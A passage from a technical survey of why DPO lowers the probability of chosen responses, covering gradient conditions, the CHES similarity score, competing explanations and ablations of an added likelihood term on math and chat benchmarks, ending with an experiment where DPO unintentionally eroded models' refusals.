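where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The chosen response loses probability when $\kappa>1$. Since a cosine is at most 1, similar directions are not enough, and the rejected response's gradient must also be the longer of the two. With a cosine of 0.7 and a rejected gradient twice as long as the chosen one, $\kappa=1.4$. If the chosen gradient is much the longer, the opposite can happen and both responses become more probable.

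Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has a larger gradient than the chosen one. Differences in length and predictability may explain this. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and a token adds little when the model already predicts it with near certainty, so long or improbable responses tend to have larger gradients. SFT on the chosen responses, which often comes before DPO, makes them more predictable and so shrinks their gradients.

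### The threshold for the likelihood term

The likelihood term multiplies the push on the chosen response by $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the relative weight. The chosen response's change becomes

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\epsilon\beta s\,\|g_w\|^2\,(1+\rho-\kappa)$$

It is positive when $\rho>\kappa-1$. For $\kappa=1.4$ the threshold is 0.4.

The worked example from the first section, with a chosen response of 100 tokens, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, starts at a relative weight of 0.2. That is half the threshold for this pair, so the chosen response still loses probability at first, though half as fast as under plain DPO. Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 would reach the threshold from the start. The relative weight also grows during training as $s$ shrinks. The table shows the example's change per step through training, in units of $\epsilon\|g_w\|^2$, assuming that the two gradients keep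 their lengths and the angle between them.

| Sigmoid factor $s$ | Relative weight $\rho$ | Chosen, DPO | Chosen, DPO+NLL | Rejected, DPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.020 | −0.010 | −0.116 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.05 | 2 | −0.002 | +0.008 | +0.001 |

The likelihood term adds the same 0.010 to the chosen response in every row, while the decrease caused by DPO shrinks as $s$ falls. The chosen response's probability therefore falls at first and then recovers. The recovery starts at $s=0.25$, when the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected response's by 1.1. At $\beta=0.1$, that is a gap of 11 between their log-ratios.

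In the last row the rejected response also gains probability. This follows from Yuan and colleagues' general condition, under which anything that makes it easier for the chosen response to gain probability makes it harder for the rejected one to lose it. In this example the rejected response loses probability only while $\rho$ is below about 1.86, so the likelihood term moves both responses in the intended direction only when $\rho$ is between 0.4 and 1.86. Such a window always contains the value of $\rho$ for which $1+\rho$ equals the ratio of the gradient lengths (here $\rho=1$). A fixed coefficient cannot keep $\rho$ at that value because $s$ changes throughout training, so Yuan and colleagues propose normalizing the two gradients.

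They also tracked the probabilities while training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. With DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both tended to lose probability. With four losses that include an explicit term for the chosen response's likelihood, the chosen response consistently gained probability. These results support the arithmetic of the condition, but they are not evidence that the summaries improved.

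### Why the gradients line up

Chosen responses lose probability partly because they share text with the rejected ones. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in a single word in the middle, such as two verdicts on a tweet that are identical except for "positive" and "negative". In their simplified model, the words before the difference keep their probability, the differing word in the chosen response becomes more likely, and the words after it become less likely.

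Suppose the word after the differing one is the same in both responses, and the model gives it probability 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", with the rest on one other word. The gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to the model's scores for the two words is then $(0.1,-0.1)$ in the chosen response and $(0.4,-0.4)$ in the rejected one. If an update to the scores in one context carries over fully to the other, then $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=0.08$ and $\|g_w\|^2=0.02$, so $\kappa=4$ for this word. The downward push on the word is stronger than the upward push because the model was less sure of it in the rejected response.

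The loss over a long identical ending can therefore outweigh the gain at the word that differs. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on such verdicts, the chosen response gained probability only when each verdict was a single word. With a shared ending it lost probability, and longer endings led to larger losses.

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair rarely differ by only one word, so Razin and colleagues instead consider how similar the responses are inside the model. A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues treat both kinds of vector as freely trainable and follow the chosen response's log-probability through training.

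Their result for one-token responses shows how probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose the chosen token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", and the unembeddings differ along one axis, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one, which is +1 on this axis, towards "Yes". If the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, the average position is −0.85. Each token's log-probability changes in proportion to its distance from that average: −0.15 for "No", −1.15 for "Never" and +1.85 for "Yes". "Yes" therefore gains the most, even though it isn't in the training pair. The unembeddings also change, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues observed shifts of this kind in real models.

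### The CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the same analysis gives a measure that one can compute before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the corresponding sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

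This score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means the chosen response has a stronger tendency to lose probability. The score is an approximation because the exact formula gives every pair of tokens its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, and set them all to 1.

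To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and took 512 pairs around each of five points from the lowest score to the highest. They then ran DPO on each subset with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring subset the chosen responses became more probable. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the drop in probability.

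Some of the score's success may come from response length, and the comparison did not include the difference in length as a rival measure. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response raises the score by adding positive terms. If all embeddings were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $100\times150-100^2=5{,}000$, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues also define a normalized score that uses average embeddings instead of sums, which is zero when all embeddings are the same, whatever the response lengths.

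Their appendix on losses with an SFT term shows that, for training on one pair in very small steps, the likelihood term adds

$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\|^2$$

to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient on the summed log-likelihood. The addition is never negative. Whether it is large enough depends on $\lambda$, and setting the total to zero gives back the threshold above. The formula concerns the chosen response alone. It does not determine whether probability that still leaves the pair goes to good responses or bad ones.

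With more than one pair, the threshold is only approximate. Razin and colleagues show that pairs from other prompts can also lower a chosen response's probability, most obviously when that response is the rejected one in another pair, but sometimes even when it appears in none of them. The chosen response in a pair with $\kappa$ below 1 can therefore still lose probability.

### Other proposed causes

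Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to a "squeezing effect". When training pushes the rejected response down, most of the freed probability goes to whatever the model already considered most likely, which is seldom the chosen response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to the rejected response's gradient, which makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes a training method that avoids sharply curved regions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the fall to easy rejected responses. The sigmoid factor should shrink the gradient toward zero for a pair the model already orders correctly, but it often leaves a disproportionately large push against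 the rejected response.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole cause. They prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyse, where only the unembeddings change and each response is one token, the chosen response never loses probability, because the push on it offsets the squeeze. Yuan and colleagues reach a compatible result for a model in which only the last layer is trainable. If such a model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, $\kappa$ is negative, at $-1/(M-1)$. So a one-token chosen response can lose probability only if the hidden embeddings change. Squeezing could still describe where the probability ends up.

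Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the share is smaller. If a response wins 6 of its 10 comparisons but the implicit rewards predict 7.5 wins, DPO lowers its probability, even though it was the chosen response in most of its pairs. This corrects the model's overestimate of how often the response wins, and a likelihood term on every chosen response works against that correction.

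When each prompt has a single pair, the chosen response wins all its comparisons, so under this rule it should always gain probability. Kim and colleagues saw this gain after one step on a single pair, but on a larger dataset many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute the difference partly to correlations in meaning between responses, which their rule does not include. This agrees with the gradient condition, where the inner product measures the same interference.

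Other work traces the fall in the chosen response's probability to the minimizers of the DPO loss, independent of any training step. Kim and colleagues show that the problem in the three-response example is general, because scaling down the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor turns one minimizer into another. *Rethinking DPO* adds that the logarithm makes reductions count for more than equal increases. From a starting probability of 0.45, a gain of 0.2 for the chosen response raises its log-probability by 0.37, while a loss of 0.2 for the rejected one lowers its by 0.59.

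Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty version of the RLHF problem, in which the KL penalty counts only the responses in the data. The penalty on a response with probability ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, every solution of the faulty problem gives the responses in the data at most 37% of their reference probability. Their lemma does not show that DPO training ends at such a solution, because solutions of the correct problem minimize the DPO loss equally well. To remove the pull toward 37%, Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the effective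 $\beta$ of a response grows as its probability falls.

### Why some fall is unavoidable

The main objection to the displacement explanation is that DPO is supposed to lower these probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue this in a section of *From r to Q* titled "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". They use the identity from the first section, which equates the average log-ratio with minus a KL divergence. The identity is only approximate for chosen responses but exact for responses drawn from the reference model. So if DPO changes the model at all, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses must go down.

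The identity constrains an average over all such responses, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues grant that the chosen ones could in principle rise while the others fall. But they argue that developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses first, so the identity applies to those too. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined if SFT came first. Without SFT, the average reward showed no clear trend, and the reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

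Even without SFT on the chosen responses, training that improves the model can make them less probable. Suppose the reference model writes good answers half the time and poor ones half the time, both responses in each pair are sampled from it, and a judge always picks the better one. The chosen response is then good in 75% of pairs, because it is poor only when both are. If training raises the share of good answers to 90% without changing the relative probabilities among good answers or among poor ones, good answers gain $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.59$ in log-probability and poor ones lose 1.61, so the chosen responses gain only 0.04 on average. If training goes on to 95% good answers, the model improves further, but the chosen responses average 0.09 below where they started.

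Razin and colleagues dispute one part of this account, since they also found that chosen responses lose probability in models that had no SFT phase. SFT on the chosen responses is therefore not necessary for the drop, though it can still enlarge it.

### Where the probability goes

The objection relies on the size of the fall, which doesn't show whether the model has improved. In the example above, the model that writes 90% good answers has an average log-ratio of −0.51 on the reference model's responses. A model that writes 90% poor answers has the same average, because the good and poor halves swap log-ratios. The identity limits how much probability the reference model's responses lose on average, but it doesn't determine which responses gain.

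The answer to this second question determines whether displacement is benign or catastrophic. Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic displacement in safety training, where refusals lost probability to harmful answers. They suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. They expect almost any displacement to be catastrophic in mathematics, because few responses are correct.

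This reply keeps the displacement explanation viable but makes it harder to use, because training curves don't show whether a fall is harmful. Theory is of limited help. For one-token responses, the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings align with the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula but say it is hard to describe in general which responses gain. If squeezing dominates, the answers the model already preferred gain, and whether that is benign depends on how good those answers are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues find that DPO after SFT on the chosen responses lowers the likelihood of all the data in favor of extrapolated responses. They worry that this could cause overfitting, which is close to the problem described by the pessimism explanation.

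Using the likelihood term to prevent the fall in probability therefore helps only where the fall is harmful. If the chosen responses are worse than what the model could learn to write, keeping their probability up has a drawback. If the displacement account is right, the benefit should be large in Pang and colleagues' setting, which uses checked solutions to mathematical problems, and smaller on chat data with many acceptable answers.

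### Predictions

The first prediction is that the likelihood term helps most on similar pairs, those with a high $\kappa$ or a high length-normalized CHES score, and does little where $\kappa$ is well below 1. To test this, one could sort a dataset by similarity and train on each part with and without the term. The parts would have to represent the model's likely responses equally well. Otherwise, the pessimism explanation could also predict a larger benefit on similar pairs, because two nearly identical responses provide little information about the reward of other responses.

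Liu and colleagues set $\eta=0.005$, which gives a relative weight of $0.005/s$. For a pair with $\kappa=1.4$, this weight reaches the threshold of 0.4 only when $s$ falls to 0.0125, and by then the implicit reward already gives the judge's choice a probability of almost 99%. If their term helps on pairs like this one, it can hardly be by stopping the fall in the chosen response's probability early in training. It could still stop such a fall for pairs with $\kappa$ very slightly above 1, or late in a long run.

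The displacement explanation also implies that any other way of preventing a harmful fall in the probability of chosen responses should bring a similar benefit. Alternatives include removing pairs with similar responses from the data, changing the divergence as Pipano and colleagues do, and penalizing only those chosen responses that drop below their reference probability. Some of these substitutes are weak evidence for the explanation, however. The penalty, for example, is itself a likelihood term that applies only below the reference probability. Filtering the data is a cleaner test because it leaves the loss unchanged, although it also changes which responses the data cover.

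Similarly, replacing the chosen responses with samples from the reference model is an informative test only if the chosen responses come from a source that the reference model was not fitted to, such as a stronger model. If SFT has already fitted the reference model to the chosen responses, the two imitation targets have nearly the same distribution, and both explanations predict nearly the same result.

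## Ablations: the same training with and without the term

An ablation removes one component of a method and leaves everything else unchanged. To ablate the likelihood term, researchers train one model with DPO+NLL and another with plain DPO on the same preference pairs, then compare the two. Pang and colleagues found the largest gains from the term, on problems where a program can check the final answer.

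### Reasoning problems with known answers

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. Their main dataset was GSM8K, which has about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training and a separate test set. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one, without checking the reasoning steps. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had at least one. They then built ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and a wrong solution, and dropped overlong examples and problems on which the model had made no mistakes. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

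They trained for at most 5,000 steps and used 1,000 held-out problems to decide when to stop. They tried $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, and chose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. They ran the same procedure on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first round used about 20,000 pairs for ARC-Challenge and about 75,000 for MATH. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly after one round.

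| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the log-likelihood term to DPO raises accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and by 5.3 points on MATH, where plain DPO leaves the model no better than before training. These gains are much too large to be sampling error. With MATH's 5,000 test problems, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is only about 0.7 points. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is weaker because the gain over plain DPO is 2.0 points, or 23 of 1,172 test questions, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. ARC-Challenge also has noisier preference pairs. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time,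 so some chosen responses contain faulty reasoning, which the likelihood term then makes more probable.

The comparison may favor the term somewhat, because Pang and colleagues report one search over $\beta$ and no separate search for plain DPO. Plain DPO might do better at a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its reference. Tuning could narrow the 11-point gap but is unlikely to close it. Pang and colleagues also compared the two losses only in the first round. The later rounds all used the term and raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, so these results cannot be used to test the prediction that pessimism matters most in the last round.

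### Likelihood curves

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell during plain DPO training, especially when training began from the SFT model. This is expected from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' argument. With the likelihood term, the chosen log-probability rose. The gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening in all of these runs. Plain DPO therefore learned to separate the training pairs, so its lower accuracy must have another cause.

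On ARC-Challenge and MATH, the chosen responses became slightly more probable under plain DPO and clearly more probable with the term. Plain DPO therefore caused no likelihood displacement on average, by Razin and colleagues' definition, but the term still added 5.3 points on MATH. This counts against the simple form of the displacement explanation, in which the term helps by preventing the chosen responses from becoming less probable.

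The average can stay flat while the chosen response's probability falls on some pairs and rises on others. A broader reply is that the harm comes from probability that fails to reach correct solutions, whether or not the chosen response becomes less likely. DPO widens the gap between the two responses, so if the chosen one hardly gains, the rejected one must lose. The lost probability goes to other responses, and since accuracy on MATH did not improve, many of those were probably wrong too. This broader explanation fits the MATH result, but it no longer predicts that the benefit of the added term should grow with the size of the fall. It is also close to the pessimism explanation, in which probability moves to responses whose reward the model overestimates.

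In another of Pang and colleagues' runs, SFT on the human-written solutions alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 63.5%, while the log-probability of the model's own chosen solutions barely increased. This is further evidence that chosen likelihood and accuracy are only loosely linked.

### Does the term only add supervised learning?

A third possible explanation is that DPO+NLL does better than DPO simply because it includes some SFT. The chosen responses are correct solutions, and training on correct solutions improves a model. This explanation doesn't rely on pessimism or displacement.

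On GSM8K and MATH, the supervised signal helps most when it acts during preference training. SFT followed by DPO reaches 60.3% on GSM8K, against 73.1% for DPO+NLL, and 10.5% on MATH, against 17.7%. On ARC-Challenge the two differ by 1.3 points, which is within sampling error. DPO lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH, and the MATH score is below that of the untrained model. When Pang and colleagues instead applied DPO+NLL to the SFT model, it reached 73.1% on GSM8K, the same as without SFT first.

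A weaker version of the explanation is that SFT and DPO each contribute the gain they achieve alone, and the likelihood term lets the model keep both. This fits the results surprisingly well. On GSM8K, the separate gains of 9.6 and 6.2 points would bring accuracy to 71.4%, and DPO+NLL reached 73.1%. The prediction for ARC-Challenge is 84.8%, which matches the observed figure, and for MATH it is 16.7%, against an observed 17.7%. Accuracies need not add up like this, so the agreement may be partly luck. But it suggests that much of the benefit is ordinary supervised learning that DPO would otherwise have destroyed. The displacement and pessimism explanations are both possible reasons why DPO would destroy it.

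SFT alone did worse than DPO+NLL on GSM8K. Training with SFT on the chosen responses also raised the log-probability of the rejected ones, which stayed close behind, whereas DPO+NLL raised the chosen and lowered the rejected. Pang and colleagues hypothesize that the loss has to include the rejected responses, because otherwise their probability rises along with that of the chosen ones. When the researchers doubled the number of pairs, SFT rose to 66.9% and DPO+NLL to 74.8%, which left SFT still 7.9 points behind. On MATH, the rejected responses contributed little in the first round, where SFT came within 0.9 points of DPO+NLL, a difference of 45 problems that could be due to chance.

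The rise of the rejected responses under SFT also gives a rough estimate of $\kappa$, the ratio that determines whether DPO lowers the chosen response's probability. After a small SFT step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2$ and the rejected one's in proportion to $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, so the ratio of the two changes is $\kappa$. Both kinds of response came from the same model and presumably started at similar probabilities. If they also rose by similar amounts, $\kappa$ was near 1 on average. In that case, plain DPO should leave the chosen responses' probabilities roughly unchanged or lower them a little, and a modest likelihood term should be enough to raise them. The curves show this pattern. The estimate is rough because the gradient condition describes one small step on one pair, while the curves average over thousands of steps and pairs.

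### Chat data that other models wrote

Pang and colleagues sample nearly all their training data from the previous round's model, so both responses in a pair already have a reasonably high probability. They say it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary for responses from other sources, such as other models. It is also unclear how their approach would do on general instructions that have no single best answer.

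Liu and colleagues tested these conditions. They followed the recipes of two public chat models, built on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and trained each with and without the term. They used UltraFeedback as the preference data for the Mistral model and a mixture of public preference datasets for the Gemma model. The two versions of each model had the same settings except for the term, which used $\eta=0.005$.

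They then compared the two versions in three ways. GPT-4 compared the versions' answers to 200 held-out prompts, of which 150 remained after the researchers discarded unusable verdicts. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4's own on 805 questions, and a second version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

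| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with term | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts won against the other version (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 17.27 | 21.01 | 13.69 | 13.85 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |

Every comparison favors the term, but most of the differences are small. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so 56% is one and a half standard errors above an even split and 54% is one. Differences in training recipe can matter more than the term. Liu and colleagues based their Mistral runs on an officially released DPO model that has a length-controlled win rate of 13.20%, while their own plain DPO model reached 21.15%. That 8-point gap is almost four times the 2.1 points that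 the term added. They also list a single random seed for each run. The fact that all the comparisons favor the term is therefore better evidence than any one figure, although the measures are not independent because they come from the same two pairs of models.

The log-probability of the chosen responses was notably higher with the term, which is surprising if the term was as weak as the formula implies. A relative weight of 0.01 makes the upward push on the chosen response only 1% stronger than the downward push on the rejected one. A difference that small could visibly change the curve if $\kappa$ was only just above 1. Alternatively, the code may have used a stronger term. The researchers' settings include a row called "eta" with the values 0.01 and 0.05. These are most likely values of $\beta$, since the text gives 0.005 for $\eta$ in both cases. If the code multiplied the summed likelihood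 loss by $\eta$ instead of $\eta\beta$, the relative weight for the Mistral model was $0.005/(0.01\times0.5)=1$, a hundred times larger. Anyone using these results to judge the theory's recommended strength would need to know which version ran.

Liu and colleagues ran another experiment on the Gemma model with a different code base, this time averaging the likelihood term over tokens and using a coefficient of 0.2. They tested arithmetic on GSM8K, science questions on the easy and challenge sets of ARC, and short programming tasks on MBPP and MBPP Plus.

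| Benchmark | Reference model (%) | DPO (%) | DPO with term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC, easy set | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The term helped on the three benchmarks where plain DPO had gained little or nothing, and added nothing on the two where DPO had gained about 4 points. This could mean that the term repairs damage DPO does to some skills, but chance could also produce this pattern. If plain DPO happens to score too low on a benchmark, its own gain looks smaller and the term's gain looks larger. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the training with several seeds.

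The gains on chat data are smaller than those Pang and colleagues found on GSM8K and MATH, as the displacement explanation predicts. The two sets of experiments also differ in model size, strength of the term, source of the responses and measure of success, so the smaller gains only weakly support that explanation.

### Repeated rounds on chat data

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the iterative approach to chat in *AIPO*. In each round the model writes new instructions and several answers to each, a small reward model ranks the answers, and the best and worst form a pair. The next round starts from the newly trained model, which also becomes the reference model.

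They measured the difference that worried Pang and colleagues by computing how probable the responses were under Mistral-7B-Instruct. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a variety of models, and the chosen ones had an average log-probability of −1.14 per token, against −1.93 for the rejected ones. For responses Mistral had written itself, the averages were −0.268 for chosen and −0.271 for rejected. The two responses in a pair were also more alike when Mistral had written both, with an average similarity of 0.86 against 0.64 for UltraFeedback.

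These two differences push the gradient condition in opposite directions. More similar responses should have better-aligned gradients, which raises $\kappa$. But improbable responses tend to have larger gradients, which also raises $\kappa$, and in UltraFeedback the rejected responses are clearly the less probable ones. These figures alone don't show which kind of data has the more severe displacement.

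Shen and colleagues tested a variant of DPO that they call α-DPO. Let $s_\theta$ be the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model minus the rejected response's, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. Plain DPO trains on $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_\theta-s_{\text{ref}}))$. The variant uses

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta-(1+a)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

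with a small positive $a$, between 0.02 and 0.05 in their search. It asks for a wider margin on pairs where the reference model already favors the chosen response, and for a narrower one where it favors the rejected response.

With this loss, the model's benchmark performance improved while the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. A fall in chosen likelihood is therefore not necessarily harmful. This agrees with Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, who consider such a fall normal. Their identity applies almost directly here because the chosen responses are selected samples from the reference model.

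Adding the likelihood term to α-DPO reduced the fall and clearly raised scores at equal answer length. Shen and colleagues compare models at equal length because repeated rounds make answers longer, and judges tend to reward longer answers. Adding the term to plain DPO had only a marginal effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that in plain DPO the term mainly stabilizes the model's output distribution.

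The marginal effect may be partly due to a weak term. The self-written chosen responses had a log-probability of −107.8 in total and −0.268 per token, so they were about 400 tokens long. At that length, coefficients of 0.2 to 0.6 with $\beta=0.1$ give a relative weight of only 0.01 to 0.03 at the start of training, compared with 0.2 for a 100-token mathematical solution under Pang and colleagues' settings. But a weak term can't fully explain the result, since coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5 improved α-DPO. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the researchers kept the best-performing setting of each method and tried six settings for α-DPO with the term but only four without it, which gave the combination more chances of a lucky result.

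### Newer models

Ablations on models from 2025 and later are scarce. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) provide one in *GroupDPO*, for a form of DPO that trains on a group of chosen and rejected responses to each prompt. They trained Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on fixed data, with up to eight chosen and eight rejected responses per prompt. They also trained a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters on its own answers to mathematical problems. They report that the likelihood term was critical for better results and for stability, because group training without it could collapse.

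The responses in the fixed data came from several models, so the result is also relevant to Pang and colleagues' doubt about data from other sources. Training on the chosen responses alone did worse than the group methods, which is evidence against the supervised-learning explanation.

Their term is fairly strong. They divide the log-probabilities by response length in the DPO loss as well as in the added term, so length cancels and the term's relative weight for a single pair is $\alpha/(\beta s)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta$ between 2 and 15, this weight starts between about 0.13 and 1.

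The gradient condition suggests why groups might be less stable than pairs. Suppose that every gradient has length 1, that two chosen responses have gradients with an inner product of 0.7, and that a chosen and a rejected response have an inner product of 0.75. In a single pair, the chosen response gains $1-0.75=0.25$ per unit of training weight. In a group of eight chosen and eight rejected responses, the weight on the chosen side is spread over eight responses, so each gets the full benefit of only one eighth of it. The upward push on each chosen response is $(1+7\times0.7)/8\approx0.74$, against a downward push of 0.75, so the response loses probability. Under these assumptions, adding a likelihood term averaged over the chosen responses makes the response gain probability once the term's relative weight passes about 0.02. If this happens in practice, the term matters more as the groups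 grow, which one could test by repeating the ablation at several group sizes.

Other developers have adopted the term without a comparison of this kind. For example, *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that grades other models' answers, reports a search over coefficients of 0.5 and 1 that ended at 1. The search did not include zero, so it cannot show whether the term helps. The choice of coefficient still matters, since *Rethinking DPO* finds that a small one leaves DPO's problems in place and a large one lets the term dominate training.

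### One change with several effects

Pang and colleagues' ablation results on GSM8K and MATH show convincingly that the term improves their recipe. It is harder to tell why, because adding the term changes training in more than one way. It strengthens the push on the chosen response, and it keeps training going on pairs that DPO has already learned to order, where DPO's own gradient has almost vanished. The model may also end up at a different distance from its reference. A fairer test would tune both versions equally and compare them at the same KL divergence from the reference, so that a difference in distance could not explain the gain.

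Even that test would not distinguish the displacement and pessimism explanations, because any response that gains probability also gains implicit reward by definition. If training moves probability to a wrong answer, we can say that the probability was displaced or that the model overrates the answer, but both describe the same change.

Training with each loss at several dataset sizes would be more informative, because only the pessimism explanation predicts that the term's advantage shrinks as the data grow. Pang and colleagues doubled the data for DPO+NLL and SFT but not for plain DPO, and drew the extra pairs from the same 7,500 problems.

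## Experiments that protect chosen responses by other means

Researchers have tested the displacement explanation by using methods other than the likelihood term to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling. They either removed the training pairs that cause the fall or changed the DPO loss. Some also checked whether the models that gave the chosen responses the highest probability wrote the best answers, and often those models did not.

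### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues found that a chosen response can lose probability even when the dataset is small and the responses are short. Their prompts ask a model whether it would say a given statement. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 at one point in training to 0.03 later. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

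Whether a drop did harm depends on which words gained probability. In the Llama case, other spellings of the same answer gained, such as "yes" in lower case, so the largest of these drops was benign. In the OLMo case, "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer, had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps. But after 25 steps " no", in lower case and with a space before it, had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the words that had gained most. Llama-3-8B also recovered when the researchers trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, but by step 100 it was well above its starting value.

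These reversals are temporary, and the reported drops are the largest between any two steps, so the drops overstate how far the finished models went wrong. The reversals still matter in practice because a normal DPO run visits each pair only once or a few times and may stop while the wrong answer is more likely.

### Refusal training

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse more of the unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. For each of about 370 training prompts, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

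After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had declined twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then trains the model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one. Both refusals can lose probability in the process, and that probability can go to compliance. This is the three-response example from the first section, with compliance as the response $c$ that is missing from the pair.

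The researchers tried three remedies: adding a likelihood term, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES score (which measures how similar the hidden embeddings of two responses are), and replacing the pairs with refusals and non-refusals written by other models and labelled by people. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses over three runs, and the effect on refusals.

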